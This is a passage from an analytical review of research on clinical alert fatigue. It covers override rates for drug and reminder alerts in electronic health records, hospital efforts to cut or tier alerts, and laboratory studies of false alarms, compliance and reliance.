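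Physicians may also have addressed a patient's depression without responding to the alert. After adjustment, psychiatrists had a 7.8 percent chance of responding, the lowest of any named specialty, although they presumably assessed the depression. Physicians responded less often when depression was already on the patient's problem list, but more often when the questionnaire score was higher, so at least some were using the information in the alert.

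### Studies that found no relation

Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014), in *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, looked for the same relation in drug alerts at a large teaching hospital system. Over four days, 461 physicians received 2,455 interaction and allergy alerts and overrode 93 percent of them. The number of alerts a physician received explained only 3 percent of the variation in override rates, and the relation was not statistically significant (R² = 0.03, p = 0.41). The researchers concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute to the high override rate.

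The study was too short to support such a firm conclusion. Physicians saw a mean of 1.3 alerts a day, or about five each over the four days. If every physician had the same 93 percent chance of overriding each alert, about 70 percent of those with five alerts would override all five. Most physicians would then have an override rate of 100 percent, and the differences among the rest would be mostly noise.

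The published R² of 0.03 and p-value of 0.41 also do not fit a comparison of 461 individual physicians. With that many data points, an R² of 0.03 would give a p-value well below 0.001. A p-value of 0.41 would correspond to about 25 data points. Bryant and colleagues may have grouped physicians by the number of alerts they received, which would hide most of the variation between individuals.

The 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues compared audits and, according to Ancker and colleagues, found no evidence that settings with more alerts had higher override rates. But hospitals differ in their software, their patients and what they count as an override. A hospital with few alerts may have removed the useless ones, or it may have bought software that gives few important warnings. These differences could hide an effect of alert volume on override rates within each hospital.

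### Response to one alert over many months

The most direct evidence for desensitization comes from alerts that prompted physicians to refer patients to a clinical trial. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, tracked the responses of 178 physicians for 36 weeks. The response rate fell from about 50 percent to about 35 percent.

The physicians had been part of a randomized study, but randomization determined who received alerts, not how many, so there was no comparison group for the decline. Physicians may have referred their most suitable patients early, so that later alerts concerned patients who were ineligible or had already refused.

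Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reports a total of 907 alerts, or about five per physician over the whole study. These alerts were too few to have overloaded anyone by themselves, though the physicians probably received other alerts too. Fierce Healthcare also reports that the response rate fell by 2.7 percent every two weeks. Ancker and colleagues describe this as a weekly decline, but 36 weekly drops of 2.7 percent would have taken the rate from 50 percent to about 19 percent. A drop every two weeks would have taken it to about 31 percent, which agrees with the 30 to 40 percent that Embi and Leonard report for the end of the study.

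Ancker and colleagues looked for a similar decline in six reminders that the New York clinics introduced during the study, measuring monthly acceptance by 46 clinicians. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one reminder, about flu vaccination for patients over 65. The researchers attribute this to the season, because patients who come in late in the winter have often had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and acceptance of the remaining three showed no clear trend.

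Six reminders is a small sample, and the system already had more than 90 in use, so clinicians could have learned to dismiss reminders in general before these six appeared. Acceptance of a new reminder would then start low and stay low. Ancker and colleagues accept that heavy exposure may have hidden desensitization.

A longer series also found no decline in acceptance. Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, studied pop-up alerts at Sanford Health, a health system based in South Dakota. The alerts warned that a patient's genes could slow the breakdown of painkillers such as ibuprofen. Clinicians accepted 60 percent of the alerts in 2020, 66 percent in 2022 and 60 percent in 2024, and the differences between years could have been due to chance. The alerts were rare, at about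 42 a month across the system. The researchers did not follow individual clinicians, so new staff who had never seen the alert could have masked a decline among those who had.

In *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015) found that the override rate for opioid-allergy alerts at two Boston hospitals rose over a decade, reaching 89.7 percent in 2013. The study did not follow individuals. Physicians often had good reason to override, since 38.2 percent of the recorded reactions were side effects such as stomach upset, not true allergies.

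### Repeated alerts and the direction of cause

Repeated alerts make all these results harder to interpret, because a clinician's response to one alert can determine how many appear later. Suppose two physicians each have a patient who needs a flu vaccine and visits four times. The first physician gives the vaccine at the first visit, which stops the reminder, so that physician sees one reminder and accepts 100 percent. The second does not give the vaccine and sees the reminder four times, including three repeats, for an acceptance rate of zero. In this example, low acceptance leads to high alert volume, rather than the other way around.

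This probably accounts for part of the association in New York, though how much is unknown. Reminders sometimes fired again after a clinician had accepted them, because some tests are due every few months. If a clinician overrode the first reminder for a patient, the chance of overriding a later one was 87.9 percent, compared with 51.9 percent if the clinician had accepted the first. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9 and 58.4 percent. Clinicians may have stopped reading the repeats, or they may have decided once about a patient and kept to that decision.

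Massmann and colleagues examined the second possibility. On average, overridden alerts involved patients with more total alerts (2.23) than accepted alerts did (2.01). The number of alerts no longer made a significant difference after the researchers adjusted for whether the patient had a previous order for one of these painkillers, the clinical department and other factors. Clinicians accepted 96.1 percent of alerts for patients with no previous order, but 25.1 percent when the last order was less than 409 days old. A physician who has seen a patient take the drug without harm has a reason other than fatigue to override the alert.

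Counting responses per alert can also make users seem less responsive when they are not. *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes an advisory that fired 1.12 times per patient before a redesign and 4.92 times after it. Users clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods, so the response per alert fell from about 60 percent to 14 percent. Murad and colleagues avoided this problem by counting at most one response per visit. Ancker and colleagues calculated acceptance as a share of all reminders, so their results are more exposed to it.

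Disagreement with the advice can also explain low response that seems to be due to alert volume. At NYU Langone, clinicians left comments on 764 of the diabetes advisories. In 160 comments they wrote that the patient was doing well or had no symptoms of low blood sugar, and in 125 that another clinician was managing the diabetes. Clinicians commented on only about 1 percent of the alerts, so these reasons may not be typical. Still, the clinicians who gave them would have disagreed with this advisory even if they had seen fewer alerts.

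### How the results could fit together

| Study | Alerts | Exposure | Relation to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancker and colleagues | Reminders | Median above 4,000 a year | Acceptance 30% lower per extra reminder in a visit |
| Ancker and colleagues | Drug alerts | Median about 1,000 a year | Unclear, with under 1% accepted |
| Murad and colleagues | One depression alert | Under 125 to over 720 reminders in 90 days | Slight rise, then a steep fall |
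| Bryant and colleagues | Drug alerts | About 1.3 a day | None detected |
| Embi and Leonard | Trial recruitment | About 5 per physician in 36 weeks | Fell from about 50% to 35% |
| Massmann and colleagues | Drug-gene alerts | About 42 a month across the system | No trend over the years |

Differences in exposure may explain part of the disagreement. A physician who sees 1.3 drug alerts every day accumulates about 117 in 90 days. That count would be in the lowest group at UCLA, where responses did not begin to decline until counts were well above that level. Bryant and colleagues may therefore have looked for fatigue among physicians who saw too few alerts to develop it. The comparison is loose because Bryant and colleagues counted drug alerts, while Murad and colleagues counted reminders.

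The type of alert also matters. Clinicians in New York and in Bryant's hospitals already overrode more than 90 percent of drug alerts, so additional alerts could not have raised the rate by much. Clinicians initially accepted reminders more often, so acceptance had more room to fall. A flat override rate for drug alerts therefore does not show that clinicians are immune to fatigue, since they may have become unresponsive before measurement began.

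Exposure and floor effects do not explain all the differences between the studies. The median New York clinician received more than 1,000 reminders every three months, which would put them in the highest UCLA group. In that group, other reminders in the same visit made no significant difference, but in New York the number of reminders per visit was one of the strongest predictors of acceptance. Repeated reminders could explain this difference, because ignored reminders that fire again would produce the New York pattern even if clinicians' attention never changed. Exposure also does not explain the results for the trial-recruitment alerts, because response fell after only a handful of them.

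Murad and colleagues also consider that physicians who see an alert often may know the condition well and need less guidance. They think fatigue is more likely because responses rose slightly before they fell. That argument is weak because physicians might first learn how to use an alert and later no longer need it, which would also produce a rise followed by a fall. According to Murad and colleagues, an earlier study by Ancker's group found slightly lower acceptance with more exposure across many alert types, but no evidence of fatigue for a depression alert.

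The UCLA study is still the strongest evidence that volume itself reduces response. It followed the same alert throughout, counted responses per visit and found the same pattern within individual physicians. It had no comparison group without the extra reminders, so other changes at UCLA during those years could explain the decline.

### Why the studies do not give a safe number of alerts

In the UCLA table, 333 reminders in 90 days is the point that separates the lower half of the visits from the upper half. The table's boundaries would fall elsewhere with a different mix of physicians, so they don't establish a limit on reminders. The true turning point, if there is one, could lie anywhere in a wide range around 333, and responses may instead decline smoothly.

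Three reminders per visit seems to be the best number, based on the New York results. If acceptance falls by 30 percent with each additional reminder, the number accepted in a visit with n reminders is proportional to n × 0.7ⁿ, which equals 0.98 for two reminders, 1.03 for three and 0.96 for four. Six would produce about as many acceptances as one. This calculation assumes that each additional reminder causes the same percentage drop. It also treats all reminders as equally valuable, though a clinic might gladly lose two acceptances of a paperwork reminder to gain one for a cancer screening.

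A safe number of alerts is one that keeps clinicians from missing useful ones, but most of these studies measured only whether clinicians clicked. Ancker and colleagues mention an exception, a 2011 chart review by Miller and colleagues of interaction alerts for the anticoagulant warfarin. Expert reviewers judged which overrides were inappropriate, and the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less critical alerts that appeared at the same time. This is closer to a measure of fatigue than a falling click rate is, but we cannot set a limit for alerts in general from a study of one drug.

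Any limit would also depend on how useful the alerts are. If the relation is causal, a UCLA physician who moves from the second exposure group to the highest would respond to the depression alert in 20 of 100 visits instead of 42. The extra reminders would have to improve care enough to justify losing those 22 responses, but Murad and colleagues did not measure their effect on care. Ten accurate alerts may also take up less of a physician's attention than three that are usually wrong.

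The counts can't be converted directly into a number of flags per summary either. Ancker and colleagues counted reminders per visit, and Murad and colleagues counted them over 90 days. Six flags in one summary might affect a reader like six separate alerts or like a single one, and none of these researchers studied a display with several warnings in one document.

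## Hospital interventions that removed, ranked or hardened alerts

Cohort studies suggest that clinicians who see more reminders respond to fewer of them. Cutting alerts can test whether attention recovers. Several hospitals have removed weak alerts, ranked alerts by severity or made them harder to dismiss. Many saw acceptance rise afterwards, but much of that rise can come from the change in the mix of alerts. Among alerts that stayed in place after a cut, acceptance rose slightly at a hospital in Boston and did not rise at one in Baltimore. The largest differences come from comparisons in which several alert features changed together.

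### The composition effect

Suppose a hospital's software produces 100 alerts, and clinicians accept 2 percent of the 90 weak ones and 60 percent of the 10 strong ones. The hospital then removes 80 of the weak alerts.

| | Weak alerts | Weak alerts accepted | Strong alerts | Strong alerts accepted | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 1.8 | 10 | 6 | 7.8 of 100 (7.8%) |
| After | 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 6 | 6.2 of 20 (31%) |

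The overall acceptance rate quadruples, although clinicians pay no more attention to any alert. This is a composition effect, meaning that the average changes because the mix of alerts changes. The number of accepted alerts falls slightly, because clinicians occasionally accepted one of the weak alerts that the hospital removed. The cut may still be worthwhile, since it spares clinicians 80 interruptions. But researchers can show a gain in attention only if acceptance rises among the 20 remaining alerts.

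The composition effect makes one well-known success hard to interpret. In *Improving acceptance of computerized prescribing alerts in ambulatory care*, Shah, Seger and colleagues (2006) describe software in 31 Boston-area practices that interrupted clinicians only for critical and high-severity alerts. It produced 18,115 drug alerts in six months. Of these, 5,182 interrupted clinicians, who accepted 67 percent of them. If clinicians acted on none of the non-interruptive alerts, they accepted 19 percent of all alerts.

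The study had no comparison group. *Computerized prescribing alerts can be designed to be widely accepted*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), compares the 67 percent with lower rates from earlier publications. Systems that interrupt for less serious problems would have lower rates even if their users were just as attentive.

Later acceptance rates from Boston clinics with a similar three-level system were also lower. Slight and colleagues found that prescribers accepted 40 percent of interruptive interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011, and the figure at Brigham and Women's Hospital was 30.7 percent in the winter of 2014–15. Clinicians may have become less responsive, but Shah and colleagues counted several kinds of drug alert, so the rates are not directly comparable.

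Physicians can accept a high share of alerts yet correct fewer prescriptions. In *A Randomized Trial of the Effectiveness of On-demand versus Computer-triggered Drug Decision Support*, Tamblyn, Huang and colleagues (2008) assigned 28 physicians in Montreal to one of two versions of the same software. One version showed alerts automatically, and the other checked a patient's drugs only when the physician asked. Both let physicians choose how severe a problem had to be to trigger an alert.

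| | Automatic alerts | Alerts on request |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing problems the software identified | 6,505 | 4,445 |
| Problems the physicians saw | 668 | 41 |
| Prescriptions they revised | 81 | 31 |
| Revised, as a share of problems seen | 12.1% | 75.6% |
| Revised, as a share of all problems | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Physicians who asked for a check probably already suspected a problem, which would explain why they acted on most of what they saw. They rarely saw problems they did not suspect. This group had also used the software less in the year before the trial, so their low number of revisions may partly reflect less interest in it. At the end of the trial, patients in the automatic group had fewer duplicate treatments, but the overall prevalence of prescribing problems did not differ between the groups.

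### Ranking alerts by severity

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centers that used the same interaction-checking service. One ranked its alerts in three levels and put a hard stop on the most severe, so prescribers could not order those combinations. The other treated every alert alike. The researchers reviewed 71,350 alerts for hospitalized adults from February 2004 to February 2005.

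Prescribers at the hospital with ranked alerts accepted 29 percent of moderately severe alerts, compared with 10 percent at the other hospital. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100 and 34 percent. The 100 percent figure doesn't measure attention, because the hard stop left prescribers no choice. Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009) reports that the most severe alerts made up only 0.2 percent of the total, so that figure had almost no effect on the overall result.

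The difference for moderately severe alerts is more informative. Both hospitals drew on the same rules, so a larger share of trivial alerts at one of them is unlikely to explain it. But the hospitals had different prescribers and patients, and the study had no data from before the first hospital introduced its ranking.

Ranking also changed the number of interruptions. AHRQ's *Impact of Tiering on Inpatient DDI Alerts* (2007), a conference slide about the same comparison, shows that the hospital without ranking made all its alerts interruptive, so prescribers there had to answer even low-severity ones. The next slide, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, attributes the higher acceptance of moderately severe alerts to fewer interruptions and therefore less alert fatigue. Prescribers may instead have responded to the severity label, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

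Even without ranking, prescribers accepted the most severe alerts more than three times as often as the moderately severe ones. They evidently still recognized dangerous combinations from the drug names or the alert text. But Patient Safety Solutions describes an outpatient study by Isaac and colleagues in which clinicians accepted 9.2 percent of interaction alerts and were only slightly more likely to accept the high-severity ones.

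The Brigham's outpatient clinics made the opposite change in May 2015, when they switched to the commercial record system described earlier. The old system had hard stops for the most severe interactions and non-interruptive alerts for the least severe. In the new one, every interaction alert interrupted the prescriber and could be overridden. Between the last six months of the old system and the first six months of the new one, interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders, and acceptance fell from 30.7 to 6.2 percent.

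The commercial system covered many more drug pairs, so part of the fall in acceptance came from the change in which pairs triggered alerts. But acceptance also fell for pairs that both systems covered, including the amlodipine and simvastatin combination described earlier.

| Drug pair | Accepted in old system | Accepted in new system |
|---|---|---|
| Citalopram and omeprazole | 29.6% | 8.9% |
| Amlodipine and simvastatin | 20.6% | 5.8% |
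| Ciprofloxacin and warfarin | 31.7% | 17.9% |

Prescribers responded differently to the same warnings, so a change in the mix of pairs cannot explain these declines. The greater number of alerts was only one possible reason. The old system warned prescribers as soon as they selected a drug, while the new one waited until they signed their orders, when they had done more work and may have been less willing to change them. Several alerts could then appear together, and the prescriber could override them all with one click. The hospital also stopped requiring a reason for each override.

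Researchers at the Brigham thought the weaker ranking was probably the main cause. They based this partly on an earlier rise in acceptance from 10 to 29 percent, which they attributed to adding levels to the old system. Paterno and colleagues report the same percentages for two different hospitals. If the figures come from there, they do not show what happened when one hospital introduced ranking.

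A hospital that ranks alerts and makes some of them non-interruptive should also expect fewer responses to those alerts, since clinicians can easily miss them. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* reports that clinicians responded much more to interruptive alerts about smoking than to non-interruptive ones. Patient Safety Solutions cites a study by Lo and colleagues in which non-interruptive alerts recommending baseline laboratory tests did not improve test ordering, though inconvenience may have contributed because physicians sometimes had to order the test by a different route.

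### Removing low-severity alerts

In March 2016 the Brigham switched off the least severe interaction alerts in its new system, which roughly halved the number of interaction alerts. Prescribers accepted 9.1 percent of the most severe alerts in the six months before the change and 12.7 percent in the six months after. Acceptance of medium-severity alerts rose from 6.9 to 9.2 percent.

These figures exclude the alerts that the hospital removed, so the removal cannot have raised the figures through the composition effect. They are the best evidence from a hospital that clinicians pay more attention to the remaining alerts when there are fewer of them. Clinicians accepted two to four more alerts per 100. The study had no comparison clinics, and the two periods covered different seasons, so something else may have contributed to the increase. Nobody reviewed whether the extra acceptances were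 clinically correct.

The gain may also have come from the pop-up's layout. A single click could override every alert on the screen, so prescribers who dismissed a list of trivial warnings might have dismissed a serious one with them. Removing the trivial warnings would make the serious one easier to notice. This explanation would fit overload better than desensitization, because it could hold even if months of excessive alerts had not changed anyone's habits.

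Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore had made a similar cut in January 2014. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a pop-up that listed interactions, allergies and duplicate prescriptions together in the same font and color. Prescribers could erase the new order or override the alerts. The hospital stopped showing alerts for interactions of intermediate severity but kept those for severe interactions.

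The researchers compared the five months before the change with the five months after it. They separately analyzed orders that had triggered only one alert, because when a window showed several alerts, they could not tell which one had influenced the prescriber.

| Alert type | Single alerts before | Accepted before | Single alerts after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 2.1% | 4,461 | 3.9% |
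| Duplicate prescription | 18,544 | 7.7% | 23,290 | 7.7% |
| Drug allergy | 2,274 | 21.4% | 2,199 | 17.9% |

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, but the change in the mix of alerts could account for all of the increase. If 4,461 of the earlier interaction alerts were severe, and prescribers accepted 3.9 percent of those and 1.5 percent of the intermediate ones, the average would have been 2.1 percent, as observed. Acceptance could then have risen without any change in prescribers' behavior. The researchers could not check this because their data from before the change did not distinguish the two severity levels.

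Duplicate and allergy alerts provide a better test because the hospital did not change their rules. If fewer interaction alerts had made prescribers more attentive in general, acceptance of these alerts should have risen, but it stayed the same for duplicates and fell for allergies. The comparison is imperfect because some duplicate alerts that had previously shared a window with an intermediate interaction now appeared alone and entered the analysis for the first time. If prescribers were less inclined to accept those alerts, including them could have hidden a small rise in acceptance.

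After the change, prescribers erased 7.4 percent of all orders that triggered alerts, up from 5.3 percent before it. But far fewer orders triggered alerts, so the number erased fell from about 3,300 to about 2,900. The study did not assess whether the lost corrections mattered to patients.

Many irrelevant alerts also remained at Bayview. The software warned about a duplicate whenever the patient had received the same drug in the past 24 hours, even if clinicians often reorder that drug within a day. After the cut, duplicates made up 77 percent of single alerts. Prescribers who had learned to expect a useless pop-up would still have been right most of the time. The Bayview researchers cite two earlier studies in which hospitals reduced their alerts but the acceptance rate did not change.

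In a smaller study, *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels*, Parke, Santiago and colleagues (2015) report that an expert panel lowered the severity of 99 of the 201 most frequent interaction alerts at one medical center. They conclude that overrides fell by 6 percent, but their before-and-after comparison is flawed. It compares 8,023 alerts from a three-month baseline with 7,270 from a one-month follow-up. If those counts cover the full periods, the number of alerts per month nearly tripled. They found no significant difference in reported medication errors, but voluntary reports over one month would be unlikely to reveal one.

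Removing alerts by severity can also lower recall without improving precision. The Bayview paper cites a study of alerts about drugs that prolong the QT interval on the electrocardiogram. Restricting the alerts to drugs that clearly have this effect would have missed more than half of the patients at risk, without making the remaining alerts more precise. A severity level describes the drugs and doesn't reflect the patient's other conditions, which also affect risk and which the software may not account for.

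### Requiring a response

Hospitals can also make an alert harder to dismiss. The *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010) tested this for prescriptions that combined warfarin with nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), such as ibuprofen, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. One group of clinicians had to respond to a customized alert, and the other received the passive alert that came with the commercial system. Success meant that the clinician did not reorder the drug that had triggered the alert.

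The customized alert succeeded 25 percent of the time (114 of 464 alerts) and the passive one 28 percent (154 of 560). After adjustment, the odds of inappropriate ordering were 1.22 times as high with the customized alert, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 2.16. An odds ratio of 0.69 would mean a success rate of about 35 percent for the customized alert, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

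Prescribers at the Leuven hospital had to enter a reason and a password to override an alert, yet the override rate was still high. This also suggests that requiring extra effort does little by itself to reduce overrides. Once clinicians have decided that an alert is wrong, a form mostly makes it slower to dismiss.

A hard stop changes what clinicians order because it removes the option to proceed, but some patients need the blocked treatment. In a trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested a nearly hard stop for orders that combined warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can increase warfarin's effect. They ended the trial early because the alert delayed treatment. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, reports clinically important delays for four patients who needed immediate treatment.

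The same review includes an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery, after which surgical infections increased. Most of the reviewed studies with data on patient outcomes reported a benefit, so these cases are exceptions, but they show that a high acceptance rate can be harmful if the advice is wrong for some patients. When clinicians can override a pop-up, their judgment corrects some of the software's false alarms. A hard stop removes that correction, so the rule needs very high precision and a quick way to get an exception.

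### Patient context and pharmacists

A hospital can add information about the patient to an alert instead of removing it or forcing an answer. A physician who sees a potassium level next to a warning about high potassium can judge the risk without opening the chart. Duke, Li and Dexter tested pop-ups with added context in a 2013 trial on high-risk patients. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng included that trial in their systematic review of 39 articles, *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (2019). However, the only design they thought appeared to increase acceptance was tailoring alerts to clinical roles, mainly by sending them to pharmacists.

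The studies in the review measured alert acceptance differently. About half counted only clicks inside the pop-up, and the others also searched the chart for a later change to the prescription. In the three studies that used both methods, searching the chart gave about twice the acceptance rate on average. In one, acceptance was 18 percent by clicks and 47 percent by chart. Hussain and colleagues therefore compared designs only across the 22 studies that searched charts.

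The mean acceptance rate was 39 percent in the 15 studies of pop-ups that interrupted prescribers and 62 percent in the seven studies of other designs (p = 0.026). In four of those seven, alerts went to pharmacists, who could then advise the prescriber. Two used mail or fax, and one ran a check only when the prescriber requested it. Pop-ups with severity levels, shortcuts to a corrected order or a required override reason did not clearly do better than other pop-ups.

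Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists may phrase advice more politely than software, take over work that suits their training and filter out irrelevant warnings. In the example with 100 alerts, filtering alone would raise acceptance from 7.8 to 60 percent if a pharmacist passed on only the ten strong ones, even if prescribers responded to each warning as before. The studies also differed in subject, since the pharmacists mostly handled alerts about antibiotics and kidney dosing.

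Filtering is probably only part of the explanation, because physicians in Leuven followed most of the pharmacists' recommendations about alerts that prescribers had already overridden. But those recommendations contained more information than the alerts, because the pharmacists had checked the chart first and could explain why the interaction mattered for that patient.

Sending alerts to pharmacists also sends them the weak ones, so a hospital that reroutes thousands of poor alerts may relieve its physicians but tire its pharmacists. At the medical center that Parke and colleagues studied, pharmacists documented the override responses, and one of their categories was "not clinically significant".

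### Separating number, severity and forced responses

| Comparison | Number of interruptions | Visible severity | Response required | Acceptance of comparable alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital without ranking v. hospital with ranking (Paterno and colleagues) | Lower with ranking | Stronger with ranking | Hard stop for the most severe | Moderately severe: 10% v. 29% |
| Brigham, old v. new system | Rose | Weakened | Relaxed | Amlodipine and simvastatin: 20.6% v. 5.8% |
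| Brigham, before v. after removal | Fell | Unchanged | Unchanged | Medium severity: 6.9% v. 9.2% |
| Bayview, before v. after removal | Fell | Unchanged | Unchanged | Duplicates: 7.7% v. 7.7% |
| NSAID–warfarin trial, passive v. customized alert | Not the main difference | Not the main difference | Added | 28% v. 25% |

The Brigham and Bayview removals were the only interventions that mainly changed the number of alerts, and they produced little or no gain. In the two comparisons with large differences, the number of interruptions, the display of severity and the required response all changed together. None of these studies tested the effect of adding a severity label alone.

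At Brigham, acceptance of medium-severity alerts fell by about 22 percentage points when the new system arrived and recovered by 2.3 points after some alerts were removed. The new system had added about 9 interruptive interaction alerts per 100 orders, and the removal took away between 5 and 6. If adding an alert lowered acceptance by as much as removing one raised it, the added alerts would explain roughly 4 of the 22 lost points.

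The estimate is higher if all drug alerts compete for attention, including those about doses and allergies. The total rose from about 9 to 36 per 100 orders with the new system, but fell only from 35 to 28 after the removal. On that basis, the additional alerts would explain about 9 of the 22 points. Both estimates assume that clinicians regain attention as readily as they lose it. If clinicians had decided that the new system's alerts were useless, six months with somewhat fewer alerts might not have changed their minds, and both estimates could understate the effect of the number of alerts.

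## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and repeated warnings

Hospitals that cut or ranked their alerts usually changed several things at once, for all their clinicians. In an experiment, researchers decide which warnings each participant sees, so they can test one cause at a time. The results indicate that people learn to dismiss frequent warnings if most of them are wrong. Repetition alone also makes people look at a warning less closely, but its effect on their decisions is harder to isolate. Most participants were students, and no experiment described here gave practicing clinicians different numbers of clinical alerts.

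### Three ways people learn to dismiss warnings

Desensitization could come from at least three processes. One is learned distrust, in which a physician who has seen 50 interaction alerts, 48 of them irrelevant, reasonably expects the next one to be irrelevant too.

A habit is an action that a familiar cue triggers with little thought. A physician who has clicked "override" in the same corner of the same pop-up hundreds of times may click it before reading the text. Justified distrust of the alerts may have started the habit, but the habit can continue after the alerts improve.

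Habituation is a weaker response to a stimulus that a person has encountered before. A physician looks less closely at a familiar alert, regardless of how accurate they think it is. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues distinguish habituation, which requires no action and happens without awareness, from habit, which ties a cue to an action that has worked in the past.

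If a hospital replaced half of its useless alerts with useful ones, precision would rise while the number of alerts stayed the same. Of the explanations for alert fatigue, only learned distrust predicts that clinicians' responsiveness would clearly recover.

| Process | Precision rises, number unchanged | Number falls, precision unchanged | Appearance varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | Response recovers with experience | Little change | Little change |
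| Habit | Little change at first, because the same pop-up prompts the same click | New habits form more slowly, but old ones persist | Response recovers, perhaps until a new habit forms |
| Habituation | Little change | Attention partly recovers | Attention declines more slowly |

In practice, the processes interact. Physicians have to read some alerts to learn that they have improved, so a habit of clicking them away could preserve distrust that is no longer justified. This might partly explain why acceptance recovered so little in the months after the Brigham removed its weakest alerts.

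### Learned distrust and probability matching

In his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described how a warning system loses credibility when the predicted danger does not arrive. Researchers now call this the cry-wolf effect and measure it as slower or less frequent responses to alarms.

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) varied the precision of warnings in the laboratory and found that people took longer to respond when precision was lower. They started from the premise that even a sensitive detector with a strict threshold has low precision if dangers are rare.

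Other experiments counted how often people responded at all. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye coordination task. Alarms interrupted the task, and either 25, 50 or 75 percent of them were true. About 90 percent of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a pattern known as probability matching. The other 10 percent took an all-or-none approach.

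Probability matching is a poor strategy when people have no other way to tell which alarms are true. If 75 percent of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random 75 percent of them is right 62.5 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), while a person who responds to all of them is right 75 percent of the time. If only 25 percent are true, matching misses three-quarters of the real dangers, and responding to every alarm is still worthwhile if a missed danger is more than three times as bad as a wasted response.

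Physicians in the emergency department described earlier did much better than random matching would predict. Alerts name the drugs involved, so physicians can judge each one individually, whereas the students knew little more about an alarm than its urgency. In 2010 Gérard and Manzey found a weaker cry-wolf effect when participants could check an alarm against the underlying data. But checking takes time, and people who check often may neglect their other tasks.

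### False alarms, misses and what people do about them

An alarm system can also fail by staying silent when something is wrong. Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction between compliance and reliance, and illustrated it with a cockpit warning for carburetor ice, which can stop the engine. If the warning often appears when there is no ice, the pilot has less reason to comply with it. Whether the pilot can rely on its silence depends on how often ice forms without a warning.

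In Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend only on precision, and reliance only on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct. The flags in the clinic summary described earlier had a precision of 33 percent and a negative predictive value of 100 percent, so a reader who knew both figures would doubt each flag but still trust the unflagged sentences.

Compliance with an aid's alarms and reliance on its silence are partly linked. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 undergraduates do a tracking task while monitoring a system for faults with an automated aid. When the aid missed faults, the students relied on it less but complied as before. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and they hurt overall performance more than misses did.

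In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler later varied precision and negative predictive value separately. Compliance depended only on precision, as the theory predicts, but reliance depended on both.

False alarms may do this extra damage because they are easy to notice. A person who investigates an alarm and finds nothing sees the mistake at once, while a missed fault may be discovered much later or never. Lower reliance also has a benefit in a hospital, since a physician who doesn't trust the absence of an alert will check for interactions without the software, but this takes time the software should have saved.

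In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eye movements of people flying simulated drones under a heavy workload. One group had no aid for detecting faults, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60 percent reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. The participants' eye movements were consistent with Meyer's distinction.

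Other researchers have found that misses do more harm than false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of cockpit alerts, found that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. It concluded that these improvements justified a higher rate of false alarms.

Two systems can both have four false alarms for every miss and still differ greatly in precision. If there are ten dangers and a system catches nine, with four false alarms, its precision is 9 in 13, or 69 percent. If there are two dangers and it catches one, again with four false alarms, its precision is 1 in 5. The second system is much closer to a typical drug alert, so a designer cannot assume that a ratio that worked in a cockpit simulation would work in a hospital.

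### When an unreliable aid stops helping

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon combined the results of about 20 studies to estimate how reliable an aid must be to help. People did better with an aid than without one if it was more than about 70 percent reliable. The margin of error on that threshold was about 14 percentage points either way.

The crossover also depends on which task is measured. In a later experiment, people monitored a system better with an alarm that was 68.75 percent reliable than with no alarm. But they had to pay more attention to the monitoring, and they did worse on another task.

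Reliability in this research usually means the share of all the aid's judgments that are correct, including decisions not to alert, so the 70 percent figure cannot serve as a minimum precision for alerts or flags. In the clinic summary, the software was right about 29 of 33 sentences, a reliability of 88 percent, but its precision was 33 percent. Software that flagged nothing would have been right about 31 sentences, or 94 percent, while missing both errors.

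### Repeated security warnings in a brain scanner

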